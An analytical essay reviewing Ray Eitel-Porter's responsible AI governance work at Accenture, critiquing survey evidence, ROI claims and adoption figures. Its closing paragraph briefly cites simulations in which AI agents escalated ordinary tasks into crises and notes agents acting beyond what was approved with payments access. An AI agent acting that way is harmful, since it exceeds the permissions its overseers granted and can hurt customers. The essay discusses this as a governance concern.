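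Most of this closely resembles the article's method. Screening by risk is a useful addition, because giving a meeting scheduler the same review as a recruitment model would waste much of the reviewers' time.

Accenture also developed mandatory ethics and compliance training for the 30,000 employees most directly involved with AI, about 6% of its 2020 headcount. The case study doesn't report how many have completed the training or whether it changed how they work. It also doesn't report how many AI systems the firm has assessed, how many it stopped or changed, or what harms it found after launch. Accenture presumably has some of these figures, since it says it monitors the programme's effectiveness.

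The case study doesn't mention Eitel-Porter either, so the claim that he designed the programme still rests on biographies like the one from the Institute for Human Rights and Business. The claim is plausible, because he was global lead when the programme began.

### Models a company buys

The checks work best when a company can see how someone built the model. A company that buys a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, often can't inspect the training data. Eitel-Porter warned about opaque tools from suppliers in 2020, but the article has no separate process for them. Suppose the hospital buys such a model to read patients' notes and flag possible disease:

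| Check | What the hospital loses | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-off | Knowledge of whether the training data included enough older patients | Judge whether the use is responsible, and test the model on each age group |
| Audit file | The training data and the code | Keep the supplier's documents, the model version, the hospital's instructions to the model, test results and approvers' names |
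| Phase gate | Evidence about how the supplier built the model | Require a minimum detection rate for each age group |
| Monitoring | Control over when the model changes | Repeat the tests regularly and after every update |

Accenture's fairness tool would also be less useful, because its first step examines the model's training data, which the hospital doesn't have. The hospital can still compare error rates between groups, because that takes only the model's outputs and the correct diagnoses. Correcting the differences is harder, because the study group's simplest method changes the score cutoff for a "yes" result, and a model that produces text may not give a usable score.

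Companies can get some of the missing information by setting purchasing standards. Accenture says it has such standards but doesn't describe them. A sensible set would require the supplier to describe its data sources, share test results for different groups, give notice before changing the model, and let the customer test it and keep logs. If a supplier refuses, the company can buy from someone else or restrict the model to low-risk uses. But a small hospital may have little bargaining power and can't easily verify a supplier's claims about its data. The hospital might get compensation under a contract, but it would still need to find the patients the model had missed.

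Testing the model in use is therefore the more important replacement. The hospital should use its own recent records for this, because the supplier may have trained the model on published test cases, and the model would then probably do better on those cases than on new patients. The hospital should also approve each use separately, since a model that summarises letters well may still be poor at spotting disease in an 80-year-old.

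## The public case for moving from principles to practice, and its evidence

After *Beyond the promise*, Eitel-Porter spent several years urging other companies to adopt checks like these. He argued that few companies had turned their principles into working controls, and that those that did would earn more from AI. The evidence is fairly good for the first claim, although the exact percentages mean little, and weak for the second.

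### The four pillars

*Responsible AI* (Eitel-Porter, Corcoran and Connolly, 2021) summarises interviews with practitioners from 19 organisations on four continents. Some of the organisations had struggled to find a systematic way to put their principles into practice. Eitel-Porter and his co-authors, all at Accenture, think these organisations had underestimated the technical difficulty and how much people and processes would have to change. Interviews are a good way to find out why companies get stuck, but they don't show how common the problem is.

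The three recommend four "pillars", which Eitel-Porter revised a year later in a report with Ulf Grosskopf, Accenture's *From AI compliance to competitive advantage* (2022). The pillars also had an ancestor. Rumman Chowdhury presented a similar set in March 2019, according to WashingtonExec's *AI Expert and Data Scientist Rumman Chowdhury's Strategic Launchpad to Ethical AI* (2019). The three sets line up roughly like this:

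| Chowdhury, 2019 | 2021 report | 2022 report |
|---|---|---|
| **Reputational:** understand the risk to the brand | **Reputational:** state a mission and tie it to company values | **Principles and governance:** set principles and a clear governance structure |
| **Governance:** accountability, traceable algorithms, thresholds for bias | **Operational:** set up governance and systems | **Risk, policy and control:** write policies and enforce them through risk management, reporting and monitoring |
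| **Technical:** explainable AI | **Technical:** make systems trustworthy and explainable by design | **Technology and enablers:** build tools for fairness, explainability and privacy into systems |
| **Organisational:** hire the right people and get teams working together | **Organisational:** new ways of working between people and machines | **Culture and training:** leaders' support and training for all employees |

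The 2022 version is the closest to *Beyond the promise* because it has a separate pillar for control. A company could arguably satisfy the 2021 reputational pillar by publishing a good mission statement, but the 2022 risk pillar requires policies, a process that enforces them, and regular reports on whether the process works.

At a Fortune magazine event in October 2022, Eitel-Porter said that the pillars "basically came from our engagement with a number of clients" (Gill, 2022, *How executives can prioritize ethical innovation and data safety in A.I*). That may well be true of both versions, but it describes Accenture's experience, and nobody has tested whether companies with all four pillars do less harm. At the same event, Naba Banerjee of Airbnb suggested money as a fifth pillar.

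### What the 2022 survey found

For the 2022 report, Accenture surveyed 850 senior executives in 20 industries. It judged that 6% of their organisations had built a foundation for responsible AI and put their principles into practice. Another 69% had some parts in place, and 25% had no meaningful capability yet.

The 6% became the headline, but the detailed answers are better evidence for Eitel-Porter's argument:

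- 62% had developed a governance framework.
- 47% had defined a framework for managing AI risk.
- 39% had begun to use tools and techniques to reduce the risks.
- About 30% had the continuing monitoring and controls that AI needs after launch.

Companies were about twice as likely to have a governance framework as to have monitoring. Eitel-Porter had described this gap in 2020, and it doesn't depend on how Accenture defined "put into practice". Executives were describing their own companies, and most people would rather exaggerate their controls than understate them, so the true gap may be wider.

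Only 4% of organisations had a cross-functional team, while 56% left responsibility for AI compliance solely to the chief data officer or an equivalent. Leaving it to one executive works poorly for something like the car insurance decision, which needs a lawyer and someone from the pricing business as well as a data expert. Only 12% had written responsible AI requirements into supplier contracts, so most had little control over the models they bought.

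However, a low score is not always a failure, since a manufacturer that uses AI only to sort invoices may not need an ethics board or a red team. The same percentages would be more worrying among companies that use AI to hire people, lend money or diagnose disease, but Accenture did not report those companies separately.

### What companies meant to spend money on

Two other survey results have different meanings in different sources. According to Gill, Eitel-Porter said that 77% of the executives called putting responsible AI into operation a top priority. He also said that 80% were allocating 10% of their AI and analytics budgets to responsible AI over the next few years, and that 45% would allocate 20%.

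In the body of Accenture's web page, both figures are about regulation. 77% called future regulation of AI a current company-wide priority, and more than 80% said they would commit at least 10% of their AI budget to meeting regulatory requirements by 2024. The summary at the top of the page gives a third version, that 80% plan to increase investment in responsible AI. So the confusion about the 80% began at Accenture, and some of the wording in Fortune may be Gill's. But Eitel-Porter did call the figures "really encouraging" and took them as a strong commitment to put principles into operation.

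The difference matters because complying with the law and treating people fairly only partly overlap. A company could spend its whole compliance budget on lawyers and paperwork for systems a new law covers, and leave untouched a biased system the law doesn't cover. If the regulatory wording is right, it also suggests that many companies were acting because they expected to be forced to, rather than because they expected responsible AI to be profitable.

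### Nearly three times the return

Chowdhury had pointed out in 2019 that the value of this work is hard to show because nothing happens when it succeeds. A number linking governance to profit was therefore obviously useful to Eitel-Porter. In *Beyond the promise*, he wrote that companies "strategically scaling AI" report nearly three times the return of companies that run isolated pilots.

The number comes from a survey that Awalegaonkar, Berkey and colleagues (2020) published in *AI*, covering 1,500 executives at companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion. Companies they call Strategic Scalers reported an average return of 86% on their AI investments, compared with 32% for companies stuck at the pilot stage, or about 2.7 times as much. The article describes this comparison accurately. A year later, Eitel-Porter and his two co-authors credited almost the same advantage to companies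 that had "put in place the right structures from the start, including considering Responsible AI", which is a different claim that the survey doesn't support.

Awalegaonkar and colleagues connect responsible AI with scaling only loosely. Employees at Strategic Scalers were 1.7 times as likely to understand and implement responsible AI. But a responsible AI framework is a defining feature of a third, more advanced group, which includes fewer than 5% of companies and isn't part of the comparison. The Strategic Scalers also differed from the pilot-stage companies in many other ways. They had larger and more accurate data, and 71% had a clear strategy and operating model for scaling AI, against about half of the pilot-stage companies. Any of these differences could explain the higher returns. Cause could also run the other way, since a company that makes money from AI can more easily afford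 a governance team.

Accenture may also have used returns to choose which companies to call Strategic Scalers, which would be a more basic problem. Awalegaonkar and colleagues write that the companies identified as Strategic Scalers had returns of 70% or higher, but their wording leaves it unclear whether this was the threshold for inclusion. If it was, the group's higher returns were guaranteed. Suppose that ten companies earn returns of 10%, 20%, 30% and so on up to 100%, entirely by luck. The four that earned 70% or more average 85%, and the other six average 35%. Those averages are close to Accenture's result, although nothing the companies did made any difference.

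The 2022 report offers a newer version of the argument. Accenture had identified a group of high performers, 12% of companies, with 50% more revenue growth than the rest, and found them 53% more likely to be "responsible by design". Even taken at face value, this says less than it seems to. Suppose that 20% of ordinary companies are responsible by design, so that about 31% of high performers are:

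| Invented figures, per 1,000 companies | Responsible by design | Not responsible by design |
|---|---|---|
| High performers | 37 | 83 |
| Other companies | 176 | 704 |
| Share who are high performers | 17% | 11% |

On these numbers, five out of six responsible companies are not high performers, so a company that adopted controls to join the top 12% would probably not succeed.

Later estimates are no better supported. Accenture's *From compliance to confidence* (2024) reports a survey with Stanford University in which executives estimated that becoming a "pioneer" in responsible AI would increase a company's AI-related revenue by 18% on average. No company in the survey had become a pioneer overall, so the executives were guessing about an effect nobody had observed.

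Other consultancies have reached similar conclusions by similar methods. EY found that organisations with responsible AI were ahead on revenue growth and cost savings. In PwC's *Driving value through Responsible AI*, 58% of executives said responsible AI can improve returns and efficiency. These firms are independent of Accenture, but they sell the same kind of advice, and the correlation all three report doesn't show that responsible AI caused the gains.

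One result counts against the idea that companies need governance to scale AI. BCG's *Are You Overestimating Your Responsible AI Maturity?* (2021) found that fewer than half of the organisations that said they had AI at scale had responsible AI capabilities to match. BCG replies that the others haven't really achieved AI at scale. But that makes responsible AI part of the definition of scaling, so it isn't evidence that responsible AI helps companies scale.

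A company the size of Accenture could run a much better test by introducing the controls in some randomly chosen business units a year before the others and comparing returns, delays and harms. None of these firms reports having tried this.

### Whether adoption is rising or falling

Since 2022, several organisations have published figures that look like updates to the 6%. Accenture (2024) announced in May of that year that only 2% of companies had fully operationalised responsible AI. In the Accenture–Stanford survey, 14% of companies were at the third of four stages, "putting responsible AI into practice", and none were at the fourth. The World Economic Forum's *Advancing Responsible AI Innovation* (2025), a playbook produced with Accenture, gives a figure of less than 1%.

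| Source | Share of companies | What a company had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Accenture, 2022 | 6% | Build a foundation and put its principles into practice |
| Accenture, May 2024 | 2% | Fully operationalise responsible AI across the organisation |
| Accenture and Stanford, 2024 | 14% | Reach the third stage on a combined score |
| Accenture and Stanford, 2024 | 0% | Reach the fourth stage on a combined score |
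| World Economic Forum, 2025 | Under 1% | Fully operationalise it in a "comprehensive and anticipatory manner" |

The figures in this table do not show a trend, because they were not all measured the same way. The 2% are companies that "self-identified" as fully operationalised, according to an Accenture case study, whereas Accenture calculated the 14% from answers to detailed questions. The World Economic Forum's wording closely resembles Accenture and Stanford's description of their fourth stage, so its figure should be compared with the 0%, not the 6%. By February 2026, the Forum's *Businesses aren't prioritizing AI governance. Here's why that holds them back* (2026) had dropped the words "comprehensive and anticipatory" and stated only that fewer than 1% of organisations had fully operationalised responsible AI.

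Companies' progress in the Accenture–Stanford survey looks very different depending on the measure. 72% of companies were at the third or fourth stage of organisational maturity, which covers policies, sponsorship and processes, but about 7% were at those stages of operational maturity, which covers specific measures against specific risks. Accenture also says that 76% had "fully operationalized" their governance model, up from 31% two years before. A company could therefore be counted in that 76% and still rank low on operational maturity.

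*Responsible AI in the Global Context* (Reuel, Connolly and colleagues, 2024) explains how the operational score works. Connolly also co-wrote the 2021 report, but Eitel-Porter is not an author of this paper. Executives first chose the risks that applied to their company. Each measure against those risks scored 100 if the company had fully put it into operation and 0 if it hadn't, and the company's score was the average. The mean company score was around 35.

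This method can penalise a company for recognising its risks. For example, a company that recognises one risk, with four possible measures, and has all four in place scores 100. A company that recognises five risks, with 20 possible measures between them, and has 12 in place scores 60, despite having three times as many measures. Reuel and colleagues found that companies with more relevant risks tended to score lower. They suggest that risk makes the work more complex, but the scoring method could also explain some of the pattern.

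The results also depend on which companies are included. Accenture excluded companies with no responsible AI initiatives from its 2024 analysis. Excluding the 25% with no meaningful capability from the 2022 survey would have raised the 6% figure to 8%. Reuel and colleagues also limited their survey to companies with revenue above $499 million, and they warn about self-selection and executives giving the answer that looks best.

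Some apparent improvements are too large to believe. The share of companies with a cross-functional team went from 4% in 2022 to 52% in 2024, probably because executives in 2022 could choose only one answer when asked who was responsible, while those in 2024 could choose several. Another Accenture survey found that 72% of companies had started on responsible AI less than two years earlier, which is hard to reconcile with the 75% that had already started by mid-2022.

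Monitoring is a weakness in both large surveys, though. In 2022 companies had more policies than monitoring, and in 2024 monitoring was the weakest part of organisational maturity, with 43% of companies yet to put it fully into operation. Most large companies now seem to have the structure that Eitel-Porter recommended, but many still don't reliably check their live systems. On PwC's (2025) more generous scale, 188 of the American executives in the top three groups were at the "embedded" or "strategic" stage and 65 were still at the training stage. Yet half of PwC's respondents named turning principles into practice as their biggest hurdle.

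### Why companies get stuck

Academic researchers have found much the same obstacles without Accenture's involvement. *Translating Responsible AI Principles into Practice* (Viganò, Cacciatori and Hauser, 2024), which cites *Beyond the promise*, reports on 11 interviews and a workshop in Switzerland. Companies underestimated the cost, often had no dedicated budget, and couldn't say who was responsible. Some believed they were doing enough when they hadn't made even basic checks, such as whether a chatbot gave toxic replies. Nine of the 11 interviewees were consultants or worked for consultancies, so the findings largely reflect advisers' views of their clients.

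One interviewee said a business manager who badly wanted a project to go ahead might look for ways around the checks. This supports Eitel-Porter's preference for a hard phase gate over a voluntary review. It also suggests the business case has limits, because a manager who believed the checks would increase profits would have no reason to avoid them.

*Beyond the promise* contains little about cost, which *Mapping and Mitigating the Pains of RAI* lists as one of five obstacles. The others are organisational barriers, technical and conceptual difficulty, cultural resistance and uncertain regulation. The second study sorts obstacles by how much control a company has over them and how easy they are to observe. This is a sensible addition to Eitel-Porter's steps, because a company can quickly name a responsible executive but can't make a legislature decide on regulation.

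Another drawback is delay. At a roundtable that the law firm Loeb (2026) held in February, most organisations had moved beyond standalone policies to fuller governance processes, but participants consistently named speed as a main source of friction and said colleagues saw long reviews as barriers to innovation. This evidence is anecdotal, and just 13% of executives in the Accenture–Stanford survey said that responsible AI slows innovation. However, the people waiting for approval may see this differently from the executives who set up the process.

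### *Governing the Machine*

Eitel-Porter returned to the argument in a book with Paul Dongha, head of responsible AI at the bank NatWest, and Miriam Vogel, chief executive of EqualAI, which promotes responsible AI. They launched it on 28 October 2025 (EqualAI, *Governing the Machine Book Launch*, 2025). *New book urges stronger AI governance for business leaders* (Hipolito, 2025) describes the book's framework as covering nine areas of risk. Fairness, accountability, privacy and explainability remain from the 2020 principles. The book adds accuracy, intellectual property, the workforce and the environment as separate areas, and includes security, which *Beyond the promise* left out.

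Generative AI is probably the reason for the wider list. In *Ray Eitel-Porter, Co-Author of Governing the Machine* (2026), a March interview for The Road to Accountable AI, Eitel-Porter describes how ChatGPT sped up adoption and exposed companies to invented facts, unreliable answers and damage to their reputations. He still wants checkpoints and red teams, and now adds technical guardrails because the output of these systems is partly random.

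A one-off check before launch can easily miss rare failures. If a chatbot gives a harmful answer once in every 1,000 replies, a test of 100 replies has about a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong. After launch, at 50,000 replies a day, the chatbot would give customers about 50 harmful answers daily. The phase gate is still worth having, but the company also needs a filter that checks replies as the chatbot produces them, and staff who look at what the filter misses.

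Eitel-Porter has also become more explicit that controls on AI should increase with the possible harm, as he says in the interview. He says employees should describe what a system is meant to do, so that people without technical training can identify a risky use and have no incentive to play it down. This approach answers part of the complaint about slow reviews. Its weakness is that people often use general-purpose tools for unintended purposes, which is one of Eitel-Porter's own six pitfalls. A tool that got a light review for one job could later be used for a much riskier one.

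### Regulation

In the 2022 report, Eitel-Porter and Grosskopf treated regulation as an opportunity. They warned that companies which waited for final rules would meet specific requirements without dealing with the underlying risk. In the March 2026 interview, Eitel-Porter describes countries diverging on regulation. He says that many multinationals treat the EU's AI Act as a global baseline, as they did the GDPR, despite uncertainty about the Act. He contrasts this with deregulation in the United States and doubts that Britain's middle course will have much influence abroad. The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, and its obligations apply in stages.

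It is less clear whether regulation makes companies more responsible. Most of the organisations that Viganò and colleagues studied saw it as a driver, although some found the AI Act too vague to act on. The Accenture–Stanford data are mixed. Accenture notes that the leading countries, such as Singapore and Germany, often have more AI policy and regulation, and thinks this probably helps. Reuel and colleagues, using the same survey, found that companies with more exposure to regulation scored lower on both kinds of maturity. Neither result shows what effect a law would have. Both could be true, since a country's rules might raise standards generally while the most heavily regulated companies have the most left to do.

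Vogel told a House panel in September 2026 that effective governance doesn't slow innovation (Revell, 2026, *Effective AI governance doesn't slow innovation, AI expert tells House panel*). She also cited simulations in which ordinary uses of AI agents, systems that take actions on their own, escalated into crises. Eitel-Porter doesn't necessarily share these views, but agents would severely test his method. A reviewer can approve a model that writes good emails and still not know what it will do with access to a payments system. The company would have to approve each permission as well as the model, and the audit trail would have to record what the agent did as well as who allowed it.
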